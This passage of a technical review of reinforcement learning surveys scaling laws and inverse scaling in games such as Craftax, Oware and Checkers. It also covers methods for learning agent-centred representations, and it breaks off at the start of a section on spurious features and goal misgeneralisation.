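The first studies of this kind found steady improvement. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Jones rated the agents on the Elo scale, which gives a player with a lead of $\Delta$ points an expected score of

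$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Ten times the compute added about 500 points until agents reached perfect play. Doubling the compute therefore added about 150 points, enough to win roughly two games in three. Jones had wondered whether performance would jump at some point, but it changed smoothly with both compute and board size.

That trend follows the best agent at each level of compute, so a large network that played badly wouldn't affect it. Neumann and Gros tested size more directly in Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five marbles on a board with rotating quarters. They trained every network for the same number of steps, enough that compute didn't limit the results. Playing strength grew in proportion to the parameter count raised to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. With an exponent of 0.88, a network with twice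 its opponent's parameters has an expected score of 65 percent.

Agents that play alone have no opponent to provide a rating, and their average return can be a poor measure of progress. In Starpilot, an agent earns 1 for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. It has to learn to aim and dodge before its average return reaches 5 or 10, but only needs a little more skill to reach 15 or 20. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore measured a policy by the least compute that a model of any size needed to reach the same return. They called this intrinsic performance, $I$, and fitted

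$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B}{E^{q}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $E$ is the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are positive constants.

For any fixed $E$, increasing $N$ makes the right-hand side smaller and $I$ larger, so this formula can't describe a network that gets worse as it grows. It closely fitted the learning curves in three Procgen games, including Starpilot, over a 512-fold range of parameter counts, which is good evidence that those agents didn't get worse with size. Hilton and colleagues lowered the learning rate as the networks widened, and they had to exclude the start of training from the fit.

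Their exponent for the best model size ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8 across the Procgen games, a two-player version of Dota 2 and a digit-labelling task. They warn against relying on the precise values, partly because they didn't retune the learning-rate schedule for each budget. The results suggest that extra size alone has limited value. According to the formula, even an infinitely wide Starpilot network would need about half as many interactions as their largest real network did to reach the same final performance.

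### Predicting larger runs in Starpilot and Craftax

Zheng and colleagues used A2C in Starpilot and Craftax. They first fitted laws for the batch size and learning rate, then used the predicted settings to compare network widths at six budgets from $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ operations. They also checked their fitted laws against runs with 10 and 100 times more compute.

To measure performance, they adapted Elo ratings to single-player games. They kept 1,024 levels out of training and ran every trained agent on all of them. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a level won it. The win rates determined the ratings, with random play set to zero. The table gives the fitted exponents, with the effect of ten times the compute in brackets.

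| Quantity | Starpilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Best batch size | 0.39 (2.5 times larger) | 0.26 (1.8 times larger) |
| Best learning rate | −0.023 (5 percent lower) | −0.082 (17 percent lower) |
| Best operations per frame | 0.44 (2.8 times larger) | 0.43 (2.7 times larger) |
| Elo rating | 241 points higher | 224 points higher |

The rating doesn't follow a power law because Elo is already a logarithmic scale. A gain of 224 points means an agent with ten times the compute should win about 78 percent of levels. The learning-rate trend is less certain than the others. Zheng and colleagues describe it as slightly positive in Craftax, but the exponent in their final fit is negative.

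The settings laws worked well at $10^{17}$ operations, ten times the largest budget behind the initial fit. The predicted Craftax settings gave an average return of 63.5, and the best settings in the grid gave 64.8. For the model size at $10^{18}$ operations, the Craftax law predicted 27.3 million operations per frame, which leaves

$$\frac{10^{18}}{2.73 \times 10^{7}} \approx 37 \text{ billion frames}$$

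The best size in the experiment was only 3 percent smaller than the law predicted. In Starpilot the predicted size was 31 percent too large, but this lowered the rating by only 8 Elo points, so performance near the peak doesn't depend much on the exact size.

The Elo predictions at $10^{18}$ operations were off by 41 points in Starpilot and 45 in Craftax. Predictions from laws fitted to the average return were much less accurate, and in Craftax the average return didn't follow a straight line over the smaller budgets. But Elo ignores the margin of victory, so an agent that wins every level by one point gets the same rating as one that wins by fifty. A rating also doesn't show which skills an agent has.

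Zheng and colleagues then trained one network size in each environment with $10^{19}$ operations. The Craftax agent used about 74 million operations per frame over 135 billion frames, and this was the run that reached 54.0 percent. A person playing at the benchmark designers' pace of about five actions per second would need more than 800 years to play that many frames. Both agents finished about 80 Elo points below the prediction. In Craftax, the rating rose by only 98 points between $10^{18}$ and $10^{19}$ operations, less than half the 224 that the law implies. The trend might be starting to flatten, or the researchers might have missed the best network size because they tested only one at this scale.

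### A reversal at small budgets

The Craftax law describes the best network size only above a certain budget. Zheng and colleagues left the budget of $10^{14}$ operations out of the fit because the results there broke the pattern. The larger of two network sizes they compared did better at $10^{14}$ operations, worse at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and better again at $10^{15}$.

They suspect the game's design caused this. On most floors, the agent has to defeat at least eight enemies before it can go down to the next. On the first floor, the entrance to the dungeon below is open from the start, but it is surrounded by stone in the middle of a mountain, so the agent learns to fight more easily than it learns to reach the entrance.

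The agents' achievements fit this explanation. Up to $10^{14}$ operations, agents of both sizes rarely entered the dungeon and progressed mostly by fighting. At $3 \times 10^{14}$, they were entering the dungeon but had largely stopped fighting. According to Zheng and colleagues, the agent could reuse the capacity it had used for fighting, so it didn't need a larger network. The smaller network then had the advantage because it trained on more frames for the same compute.

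Craftax's rewards encourage this switch. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) first gave agents 1 point for every achievement, but the agents usually died soon after entering the dungeon and learned to stay out. To encourage them to enter, the designers sorted the 65 achievements into four levels of difficulty, worth 1, 3, 5 and 8 points. An agent that skips optional fights to reach the dungeon is responding to that change.

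This reversal is weak evidence that size itself does harm. The larger network lost at equal compute, where it had trained on fewer frames, and it might have matched or beaten the smaller one given the same number. It also regained the lead at about three times the compute budget. An agent that has entered the dungeon has to fight again to go deeper, so it presumably needs both skills at once, and a larger network would help.

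### Ray interference

Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the reversal is linked to ray interference. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Ray Interference* for a pattern in which an agent learns its skills one at a time, with long plateaus in between, even when learning them together would be faster. The pattern occurs only when learning one skill interferes with another and the agent learns more slowly about whatever it does badly.

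Their simplest example has two signals, say red and green, and two levers. The left lever pays 1 on red and the right lever pays 1 on green. The policy has a separate parameter for each signal, plus a shared one that sets its general preference for the left lever. Learning to pull left on red raises the shared parameter, which makes the mistake on green more likely. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the probabilities of a correct choice on red and green, then with very small updates $J_1$ changes at the rate

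$$\dot{J}_1 = 2g_1^2 - g_1 g_2$$

where $g_1$ is $J_1$ times the probability of a mistake on red, $1-J_1$, and $g_2$ is the same product for green. The rate for $J_2$ has the two swapped. The first term is what the agent learns from the signal itself, and the second is the damage from learning about the other.

Suppose the agent is right 30 percent of the time on red and 2 percent on green. Then $J_1$ rises at a rate of 0.084, while $J_2$ falls at 0.003. If we follow the equations forward, success on green drops below 0.2 percent before it recovers, and by then success on red is above 99 percent. The recovery is extremely slow because the agent almost never pulls the right lever on green, so it almost never sees the reward it needs to learn. Even with red fully learned, $J_2$ would rise at a rate of less than 0.00001.

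Schaul and colleagues found that the pattern vanished when they removed either condition. They removed the first by giving each signal its own parameters, and the second by having the agent learn from random choices or from examples labelled with the correct lever. With eight signals instead of two, agents passed through more plateaus, each much longer than the last.

The Craftax result fits this theory only in part. In the lever example, the agent keeps its first skill while the second is delayed, but in Craftax, fighting declined as dungeon entry improved. The theory also doesn't explain why a larger network would suffer more. Schaul and colleagues suggest changing the network's capacity or structure to reduce interference. In Zheng and colleagues' explanation, the smaller network wins because of its extra frames, and ray interference would account only for the switch between skills.

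Schaul and colleagues propose two control experiments, one that changes the network to reduce interference and one that fixes the data or makes it more off-policy. If the plateaus then fade, ray interference was probably the cause. Zheng and colleagues report neither control. Their success rates also don't show whether the agent had forgotten how to fight or had just stopped fighting. They could test this by placing it next to an enemy with the dungeon closed. They used only two network sizes, five random seeds and one algorithm, and they note that a different algorithm might scale differently.

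### Board games where larger networks lose

The decline in two board games is harder to attribute to a lack of data. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) extended their earlier work to Checkers and Oware, a game in which players sow seeds around twelve pits and capture them. In both games, ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point, then began to fall. Agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings in Oware, so at least in that game the peak was below perfect play.

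Neumann and Gros looked for the cause in how often each position comes up. When they ranked positions from most to least common, the frequency of the position at rank $n$ was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n^{\alpha}}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0.75 and 1.05, depending on the game. This pattern is called Zipf's law, and it also describes how often words occur in a language. If $\alpha$ is 1, the hundredth most common position occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one.

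A simple branching game shows where the pattern comes from. In this game there are always seven possible moves, and no two sequences lead to the same position. If moves are random, the first move leads to 7 positions, each occurring in one game out of 7. The second leads to 49, each occurring in one game out of 49, and the third leads to 343. Positions become rarer at about the same rate as they become more numerous, which gives an exponent of about 1. In a real game, the rules and the players' preferences smooth out these steps in frequency.

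*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) had used a similar idea to explain why language models improve smoothly with size. It treats a model's abilities as separate skills, which a network learns in order from the most to the least useful for its training data. A larger network has room for more skills, so it also learns some of the less useful ones.

AlphaZero partly fits this account. In Connect Four, its networks judged common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the common ones come early in the game and are harder, taking an exact solver far more time. How often a network had seen a position therefore mattered more than how hard it was. But the error rose gradually as positions became rarer, instead of jumping at the point where a network should run out of capacity.

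Neumann and Gros also varied how much randomness the trained agents used in choosing moves. Less randomness made the frequencies of the rarer positions fall more steeply and changed how quickly strength grew with network size. Across the range of randomness they used, the agents' chance of picking the best move in a given position stayed the same, so Neumann and Gros attribute the change in scaling to the mix of positions. At the lowest levels of randomness, a few popular games accounted for 75 to 90 percent of the positions, which makes the role of rarer positions harder to judge.

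### Better endgames and worse openings

Connect Four and Pentago boards fill up during play, so the number of possible positions keeps growing. Oware and Checkers boards empty as players capture pieces, so few positions are possible near the end. There are 992 ways to place two opposing kings in Checkers and 1,728 ways to distribute three seeds in Oware. Many games end in the same few positions, which become nearly as common as the openings. In Oware, the hundred most common positions are all openings, but just further down the frequency ranking, more than 80 percent are endgames.

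The Oware networks' errors followed this divide, with larger networks predicting outcomes better for late positions and worse for early ones. Neumann and Gros found that the larger networks had lower total error but played worse. This is possible because errors in the opening harm play more. Near the end, so few continuations remain that AlphaZero's search can find the right move with little help from the network.

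The largest network learned the openings at first but later got worse at them. Its error on early positions fell, levelled off and then rose towards the end of training, while its error on late positions kept falling.

Neumann and Gros suggest that shifting targets caused the forgetting. AlphaZero trains its value estimate on the results of its own games, which change as it improves. A typical opening might lead to a draw between weak players but a win for the first player between strong ones. A position two moves from the end has nearly the same result at any level of play. The targets therefore change during training for openings but hardly at all for endgames.

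This could hurt only large networks. Suppose a small network has room for 150 positions, nearly all of them openings, and a large one has room for 10,000, mostly endgames. When the results of openings change, almost everything the small network has learned becomes wrong, so its error is high and it relearns the openings. Only about 1.5 percent of the positions the large network has learned become wrong, so its overall error stays low and it could fail to relearn the openings, especially if the change in targets also leaves some of its neurons dormant and reduces its usable capacity.

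The example counts each position once, but training uses common positions more often. Under Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, the 150 most common of 10,000 positions make up 57 percent of all occurrences. Errors on the openings should therefore still have a large effect on the large network's training. For the proposed mechanism to work, something else must also hinder relearning, such as lost plasticity, and Neumann and Gros didn't test for that directly in these agents.

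### Testing the endgame explanation

Neumann and Gros removed all late turns from the training data in Oware, and the decline remained. Removing them should have helped if learning the endgames crowds out the openings. They suggest that the skills that large networks overfit only partly correspond to late positions. A single skill, such as recognising when a pit is open to capture, can apply to thousands of positions, so counting positions may give the wrong order of learning. Their analysis also left out positions that occurred only once, which make up most of the positions in the training data.

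Prediction error may not be a reliable guide to playing strength either. In 2022, the same researchers found that a network's error on solver-labelled positions in Connect Four and Pentago poorly predicted how performance scaled. Yet the later explanation for weaker play relies on errors in early and late positions.

The two games with inverse scaling differ from the other two in how often endgames recur, but they are also both about capturing pieces, whereas the other two are about completing a line. The effect on position frequencies is also much harder to see in Checkers than in Oware. A stronger test would change the rules of one game to make its endings more or less varied, then compare networks of several sizes on each version.

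The training settings could also be responsible. In *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Neumann and Gros, 2022), Oware ratings rose with network size across the whole range tested. Neumann and Gros warned that the trend would eventually break if the settings stayed the same as networks grew. Their Oware runs lasted 2,000 training steps, while the Oware and Checkers agents of 2024 used the settings of the Connect Four and Pentago runs, which lasted 10,000. The shorter runs may have ended before the networks started to forget, or the networks may have been too small to reach the turning point.

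Neither paper adjusted the learning rate or batch size to the network's width. Hilton and colleagues lowered the learning rate for wider networks and saw no decline. Fu and colleagues found that larger critics can use larger batches, so a single batch size might favour some networks over others. These results come from algorithms other than AlphaZero, which would need its own test. Researchers could retune both settings at each network size and record the errors on openings throughout training.

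So far, inverse scaling in Oware and Checkers has been shown beyond a certain network size under one set of training settings. The drop in playing strength is well supported, but the explanation for it isn't. In Craftax, the larger network fell behind only over a narrow range of budgets, and nobody has yet shown that it would also do worse with equal experience.

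## What a learner encodes about itself and what it controls

An agent's score doesn't show what its network has learned about the agent itself. A robot that reliably picks up a cup may track where its hand is, or it may only have learned which movements go with which patterns of pixels. A larger network can store more about the agent, but also more about unrelated scenery.

An agent-centred representation is an internal encoding organised around the agent, its body, its viewpoint or what its actions can affect. Researchers use "agent-centred" and related terms in four senses:

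- An encoding can keep only what the agent controls or what affects its control. For a robot arm, it might record the arm's position and ignore a television in the background.
- An encoding can separate the agent's body from the scene, with some features for the robot and others for the kitchen around it.
- An encoding can describe objects relative to the agent, so that a pot is 5 pixels to the player's right wherever the two are on the screen.
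- A theory can be agent-centred if it sets out to explain agents, and not only the environments they act in.

These senses don't always cover the same things. A block a robot can push belongs in an encoding of what it controls, but it isn't part of the robot's body. The distance to an opponent belongs in a relative encoding, although the agent doesn't control the opponent.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue for agent-centred theory and describe the field's focus on environments as an "environment spotlight". Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, which specifies the states, actions, rewards and the chance of moving from one state to another. They have no equally standard model of an agent. Q-learning doesn't fill the gap, because it is only one way an agent could work. Abel and colleagues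 want a standard model of an agent to clarify, among other things, where an agent ends and its environment begins. Without an agreed answer, each method for learning agent-centred encodings draws that boundary in its own way.

### Predicting actions to find what they control

Suppose a robot arm has 9 possible positions and stands beside a screen with 10 pixels, each of which turns on or off at random. The screen can show $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns, so a camera can record $9 \times 1{,}024 = 9{,}216$ different images, but the arm's actions only move it among its 9 positions. Telling all the images apart takes about 13.2 bits, 3.2 for the arm's position and 10 for the pixels. A network that learns to reconstruct its input has to store all 13.2 bits.

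The control-endogenous state is the part of an observation that the agent can control or that affects its control, such as an obstacle in the arm's way. Exogenous information, like the flickering pixels, changes regardless of what the agent does. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, present an algorithm called AC-State that learns to keep the control-endogenous state and discard the rest. It needs no reward:

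1. The agent takes random actions and records an image after each one.
2. The algorithm picks two images from the recording, $x_t$ and $x_{t+k}$, which are $k$ steps apart. It varies $k$ at random up to some maximum.
3. An encoder $f$ turns each image into one of a limited number of codes.
4. A second network receives the two codes and the number $k$, and predicts $a_t$, the action that the agent took just after the earlier image.
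5. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error,

$$-\log P\big(a_t \mid f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}); k\big)$$

and a further penalty pushes the encoder to keep as little information about the image as it can.

In the example, the arm's position in the two images helps predict the action. The pixels don't help, because neither the arm's movements nor its random choices depend on them. Nine codes therefore predict the actions as well as 9,216 would. The penalty on information is essential because without it, the encoder could give every image its own code and still reach the lowest possible error.

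### Why one step isn't enough

A simpler method predicts each action from two consecutive images. Lamb and colleagues show how this can fail on a ring of six positions, where the agent moves one place forward or back at each step. An encoder could give positions 1 and 4 the code A, positions 2 and 5 the code B, and positions 3 and 6 the code C. A change from A to B would always mean a forward move, a change from A to C would always mean a backward one, and the other changes would be just as clear. The method would then predict every action perfectly, even though the encoder doesn't distinguish opposite positions on the ring.

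The same thing happened with a real robot arm that moved among nine positions in a three-by-three grid, with walls between some of them. The one-step method merged the three positions in the middle row. Longer time gaps can prevent this. If the arm starts at the top centre and is at the left of the middle row two moves later, it must have moved left and then down. If it ends at the right of the middle row, it must have moved right first. If the encoder gave both endpoints the same code, the second network could not predict whether the first move was left or right, so training pushes the encoder to give them different codes.

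Longer gaps don't help on the ring, however, if the agent has to move at every step. Its distance from its start is then even after an even number of moves and odd after an odd number. Positions 1 and 4 are three places apart, so the agent can't reach both from the same start in the same number of moves. Because the second network is given the number of moves, merging the codes for these positions never causes it to make a mistake. Adding an action that keeps the agent in place would solve the problem, and the robot arm had one.

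No guarantee for AC-State can therefore cover an environment with this strict alternation. The proof that Lamb and colleagues give concerns an encoder with unlimited data and perfect training. It says that the smallest encoding with the best action predictions is exactly the control-endogenous state, provided that several conditions hold:

- Each image reveals the full state.
- The exogenous part never affects the part that the agent controls.
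- There are finitely many controllable states, and actions have predictable effects on them.
- The agent can get from any controllable state to any other within a limited number of steps.
- The policy that gathers the data visits every controllable state, tries every action there and ignores exogenous information.

Random actions satisfy the requirement to ignore exogenous information but may explore too slowly. The other conditions rule out smooth, continuous movement and robots that can break or get permanently stuck.

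The experiment with the real arm used 14,000 images, collected over six hours beside a television, flashing lights and moving toys. The researchers then trained a separate network to work out the arm's true position from its encoding, which a guess would get right 11 percent of the time.

| What the encoder learned to do | Arm position recovered |
|---|---|
| Predict actions over several steps (AC-State) | 99.83% |
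| Predict actions over one step | 86.75% |
| Tell images apart (contrastive) | 33.05% |
| Predict the next image | 21.30% |
| Reconstruct the image | 20.82% |

The encoding also helped with exploration. In a set of nine mazes, each with its own moving agent, the learner controlled only one agent, and some actions sent that agent back to the start. The learner used its codes as a map to plan routes to places it had rarely visited. It found all 68 positions within 25,000 steps with AC-State, compared with 20 when it used encoders trained to reconstruct images or to tell them apart.

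### Measuring how much actions can change

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has over what happens next. Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Information Prioritization through Empowerment in Visual Model-Based RL*, use it to train an encoder and a policy together. They maximise the information that an action $A_t$ carries about the next encoded state $Z_{t+1}$, given the current one:

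$$I(A_t; Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t) = H(A_t \mid Z_t) - H(A_t \mid Z_t, Z_{t+1})$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty, measured in bits. The formula takes the uncertainty about the action before seeing its result and subtracts the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose the arm's nine positions form an open grid, the arm chooses among four directions with equal probability, and a move into the edge leaves it where it is. At the centre, the next position reveals exactly which of the four actions was taken, so it gives 2 bits of information about the action. In a corner, half of the moves leave the arm in place. When that happens, two actions are still possible and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. This averages to 0.5 bits over all moves from the corner, so the next position gives 1.5 bits. An encoding of the flickering pixels alone would give 0 bits, because the pixels reveal nothing about the action.

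Strictly, empowerment is the highest mutual information between actions and their results that any way of choosing actions can reach. In the corner this is 1.58 bits, since the arm could try the useless moves less often. A policy that maximises empowerment moves toward the centre, where its actions have more distinct results, and this can encourage exploration when rewards are rare.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues present a theorem that maximising this quantity recovers the controllable part of the state. Their proof shows that an encoding of the controllable part reaches the maximum, but it doesn't rule out a coarser encoding that does too. On the six-position ring, the three merged codes already carry the full 1 bit about each move. The objective covers only one step, so it has the same weakness as one-step action prediction. Their full method also trains each encoding to match its own image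 and not others, which can help keep the merged positions distinct.

The experiments used simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite with videos playing in the background, some of which showed a similar robot that the agent didn't control. Agents trained with the method earned up to 20 percent more reward than earlier agents after a million steps. Leaving empowerment out of the policy's objective lowered performance, most clearly early in training on two tasks with rare rewards. Better exploration therefore accounted for part of the gain.

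In *Agent-centric learning*, Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) propose applying empowerment to an agent's own knowledge. In their example, an agent that collects small programs for playing melodies would prefer a collection it can change in many different ways with predictable results. A very large network that could produce any melody might do badly by this standard, because a small change to its parameters could alter the music unpredictably. The agent would then have less control over what it knows, despite the network's greater capacity.

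### The traffic light

A self-driving car can't control a traffic light but has to obey it. In the mathematical model behind AC-State, the light affects the car's control, and so belongs in the control-endogenous state, only if it changes the physical result of an action. A red light doesn't do this, because a car that accelerates still moves forward. The light is therefore exogenous, and a perfect AC-State encoder would discard it.

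If a red light also lowered a barrier, it would change where the car ends up, so the encoder would need to keep information about the light. But if the light changed at random, the car's actions would no longer have predictable effects, and the proof wouldn't apply.

Discarding the light can reduce the reward the car earns. Suppose the light is red half the time, and the car gets 1 point for crossing on green, loses 10 for crossing on red and gets nothing for waiting. A car that sees the light crosses only on green and averages 0.5 points per decision. A car whose encoder has discarded the light would average −4.5 if it always crossed, so its best option is to always wait and get 0. Enlarging the policy network wouldn't help, because the encoder has already removed the information the policy needs. Lamb and colleagues state that their encoding is enough for the best possible behaviour only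 if the reward doesn't depend on exogenous information.

The data can also change what the encoder keeps. Suppose the recordings come from a driver who obeys the light, and the car moves forward one place in two time steps. It waited either before or after moving. If the light was red at the start, the driver probably waited first, so the light's colour helps to predict the first action. An encoder trained on these recordings could keep the light even though the car doesn't control it. This is why the proof needs a data-gathering policy that ignores exogenous information. It also means that data from a well-trained agent could produce a different encoding than random data would.

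### Keeping what the agent can't control

Bharadhwaj and colleagues divide the state into parts that actions influence, parts that actions don't influence but that still affect the reward, and distractors. The traffic light is in the second group. To keep the light in the encoding, they add terms to the empowerment objective, including one for how well the encoding predicts the reward. This works only if the agent's experience shows that the light matters. A car that has learned always to wait gets a reward of 0 whether the light is red or green, so predicting its rewards no longer requires encoding the colour.

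*Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* (Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet, 2022) describes an encoder that stores controllable and uncontrollable features separately. One part of the encoding is trained to predict its own next value from the current encoding and the agent's action. The other part is trained to predict its next value without the action, which discourages it from storing anything the agent controls. An opposing network is trained to predict the uncontrollable part from the controllable one, and the encoder is trained to prevent this. A further loss term keeps the encodings of different images apart, because otherwise the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same code.

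In a test with four mazes, the encoder used two numbers for the agent's position and a third for the layout of the walls. The prediction of the agent's next position uses all three, because a wall can block a move. Kooi and colleagues class walls as uncontrollable, whereas AC-State includes obstacles in the control-endogenous state. Kooi and colleagues' encoding could keep a traffic light without a reward, but it could also keep a passing bus, because the method doesn't distinguish uncontrollable things that matter from those that don't.

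### Separating the body from the scene

A robot's designers usually know what it looks like, so they can tell the network directly which part of the image is the robot. Gmelin, Bahl and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RL via Disentangled Environment and Agent Representations*, do this with a mask, a black-and-white picture of the pixels that the robot occupies. Their method, SEAR, splits the encoder's output in two. One half learns to predict the mask, and the other learns to reconstruct the whole image. The total training loss is

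$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} + c_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} + c_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the importance of the two added tasks. The separation is only partial, because the whole image includes the robot and the second half therefore has to describe it too.

Gmelin and colleagues expect this to help because most manipulation begins with moving the hand to an object. An agent that clearly encodes its arm can learn to make this movement before it learns how objects react to touch.

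SEAR matched or beat the best of four other methods on each of 18 simulated tasks, which used five robots, including arms and a hand. It was the best method on two of three hand tasks, one of three kitchen tasks and both tasks with distracting backgrounds. But when a single agent learned 50 tasks, SEAR only matched the other methods, so its advantage may not extend to large and varied sets of tasks.

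Both predicting the mask and splitting the encoding seem to contribute to the gain. The agent performed worse when it was given the mask as an extra input instead of having to predict it, and also when it predicted the mask without splitting the encoding. The masks didn't have to be accurate, since performance hardly fell when the researchers added noise to them or used rough patches around the robot's joints.

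In a team game, an agent has to distinguish itself from its teammates as well as from the scenery. In *Agent-Centric Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Shang, Espeholt and colleagues trained players for simulated five-a-side football. All the players on a team shared one network, and each player's input marked its own position on a map of the pitch. The basic network processed each player separately. The agent-centred version added an attention layer that combined each player's features with those of its teammates, using learned weights for how much each teammate mattered. Some networks were also trained to predict each player's own position at the next step.

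Against a strong opponent trained by self-play, only the teams with attention learned to win on average. In 20 matches against a team without attention, the team with attention won 12, drew 4 and lost 4. In a public league where each agent played 300 matches, the version with both attention and location prediction had an Elo rating of 1,992, compared with 1,841 for attention alone. Two agents without attention had ratings of 1,659 and 1,630. The agents with attention had trained against those two, which had trained by self-play, so better practice rather than attention might explain some of the gap.

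Location prediction often made learning faster, and it worked better when an agent predicted only its own location than when it predicted everyone's. Its effect on final strength was less consistent: in a tournament between the researchers' agents, it raised the rating of the network with attention from 147 to 182 but lowered that of the basic network from −323 to −420. Attention made performance worse in an eleven-a-side game where the network controlled only one player at a time. Shang and colleagues think this is because cooperation matters less there. If so, attention helped mainly by improving coordination with teammates, not by helping an agent know more about itself.

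### Describing objects relative to the agent

In the Atari game Asterix, the player moves between platforms and collects objects such as cauldrons. If the player is at (1, 0) and a cauldron is at (1, 5), the right move is the same as when the player is at (3, 4) and the cauldron is at (3, 9). A network that receives screen positions has to learn this for each platform. Subtracting the player's position from the cauldron's gives (0, 5) in both cases.

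Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, apply this subtraction to the position and velocity of every object. They call the reference object the anchor. If the anchor faces a particular direction, they also rotate the scene to match:

$$\Delta p_i = R\,(p_i - p_{\text{anchor}})$$

where $p_i$ is an object's position and $R$ is the rotation. The agents receive a list of objects taken from the game's memory, so they don't have to find the objects in an image.

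The researchers trained agents with PPO on 13 Atari games, with five runs per game. They used a transformer, which handles the objects as a set, and a simpler network that receives them as one long list. They then changed the games without retraining the agents, by shifting the whole picture or altering details such as the enemies or the level. Results are interquartile means of the human-normalised score.

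| Network and input | Score | Lost after a shift | Lost in altered games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, screen positions | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 1.10 | about 1% | 4% |
| Simpler network, screen positions | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Simpler network, relative positions | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| Image network, pixels | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |

The result for shifted pictures follows from the subtraction. If every object moves by the same amount, the differences between them stay the same, and so does the network's input. The results for altered games are more informative because they weren't certain in advance.

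The transformer's jump from 0.54 to 1.10 probably overstates the value of relative positions. In Ms. Pac-Man, the transformer with screen positions scored 217, while the simpler network scored 2,399 from the same kind of information, so screen positions alone can't explain the transformer's low score. Derstroff and colleagues took their training settings from earlier work without further tuning, and those settings might not have suited the transformer. A few games also account for much of the jump, especially Asterix, where the average score rose from about 10,800 to 213,500. The simpler network's gain of 0.15 may be a better estimate of the encoding's effect.

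Relative positions can also discard useful information, because subtracting the player's position removes the player's own location on the screen. The network can often recover that location from objects that don't move. The transformer scored lower in Pong with relative positions, 13 compared with 18, and the researchers suspect that the missing location made the game harder. Its average also fell in Kangaroo, but one unusually good run with screen positions explains that difference.

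The choice of anchor made an even larger difference in Tag, a simple game where the player chases a moving target among distractors. With screen positions, the transformer caught the target 1.8 times in 500 steps. It made 22.4 catches with the player as the anchor and 20.7 with the target, but only 1.4 with a fixed landmark and 0.7 with a distractor. Centring the encoding on either the player or the target worked because both made the relation between the two easy to read.

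In simulated table football, where the agent controls eleven figures, the best reference point for positions may be the ball, which is what the researchers used. Across 50,000 goals, the transformer that used these relative positions conceded 73 to the one that used screen positions and 330 to a simpler network.

### Looking inside trained networks

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's features while the network stays fixed. The network that recovered the robot arm's position from AC-State's codes was a probe. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) used a simpler check, comparing an agent's features with the true position of the small square it pushed around a grid. The agent's network learned the features together with a policy for changing each one, and training rewarded actions that changed one feature while leaving the others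 alone. An action that changed one feature by 0.9 and the others by 0.1 in total scored 0.9. Two features tracked the square's horizontal position and two its vertical position, although the network had never received either as a number.

In another test, the agent could move two handwritten digits separately, and the features recovered the positions of both. Control alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the agent's body from other objects it can move. If a robot can move a block as reliably as its hand, it might encode the two in the same way.

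Other checks have been less direct. Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared distances between encoded states with distances between the simulator's true states. Their method matched the true distances about 20 percent better than the closest alternative. Gmelin and colleagues mapped which parts of the image activated their encoder. Some channels responded mostly around the robot and others around objects, but the two weren't fully separate.

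All of these networks had an extra training objective that encouraged them to store such information. An agent trained from reward alone may store its position only as precisely as the task requires. An agent could also encode its position without encoding its influence. Researchers could test for influence by training a probe to predict, from the network's features, whether the agent's own action caused the latest change in the image.

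None of these comparisons isolates network size, because they vary the training objective, the input or the network's design. The closest is a test of AC-State in the mazes, in which Lamb and colleagues changed the number of available codes. With 50 codes for 68 positions, the agent explored 81 percent of the positions, and with 80 codes it explored all of them. An encoding can therefore be too small for what the agent controls. Lamb and colleagues kept the encoder the same, so the test doesn't show what a larger one would store.

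These results leave open whether larger learners encode more about themselves. To find out, researchers could train agents of several sizes from reward alone and probe each one for its position, its influence and irrelevant background details. They would need to compare each trained network with an untrained one of the same size, because a probe that reads 4,096 features may do better than one that reads 512 even if training has taught the larger network nothing extra about the agent. They could also alter the encoded position and see whether the agent's actions change to match, because a network can store a fact without using it.

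## Spurious features and unintended goals

An agent can earn full reward in training by relying on something that has little to do with its task. In one version of Sonic the Hedgehog, the agent earned reward for moving right, and the pixels that most affected its output included the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent shown only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average score on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

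Observational overfitting occurs when an agent fits details of its observations that are irrelevant to how the environment works. Shortcut learning is a broader term for relying on any cue that predicts success in training but not elsewhere, including real parts of the game such as an opponent's position. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. This differs from reward hacking, which is caused by a wrong reward.

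### Perception, skill or aim

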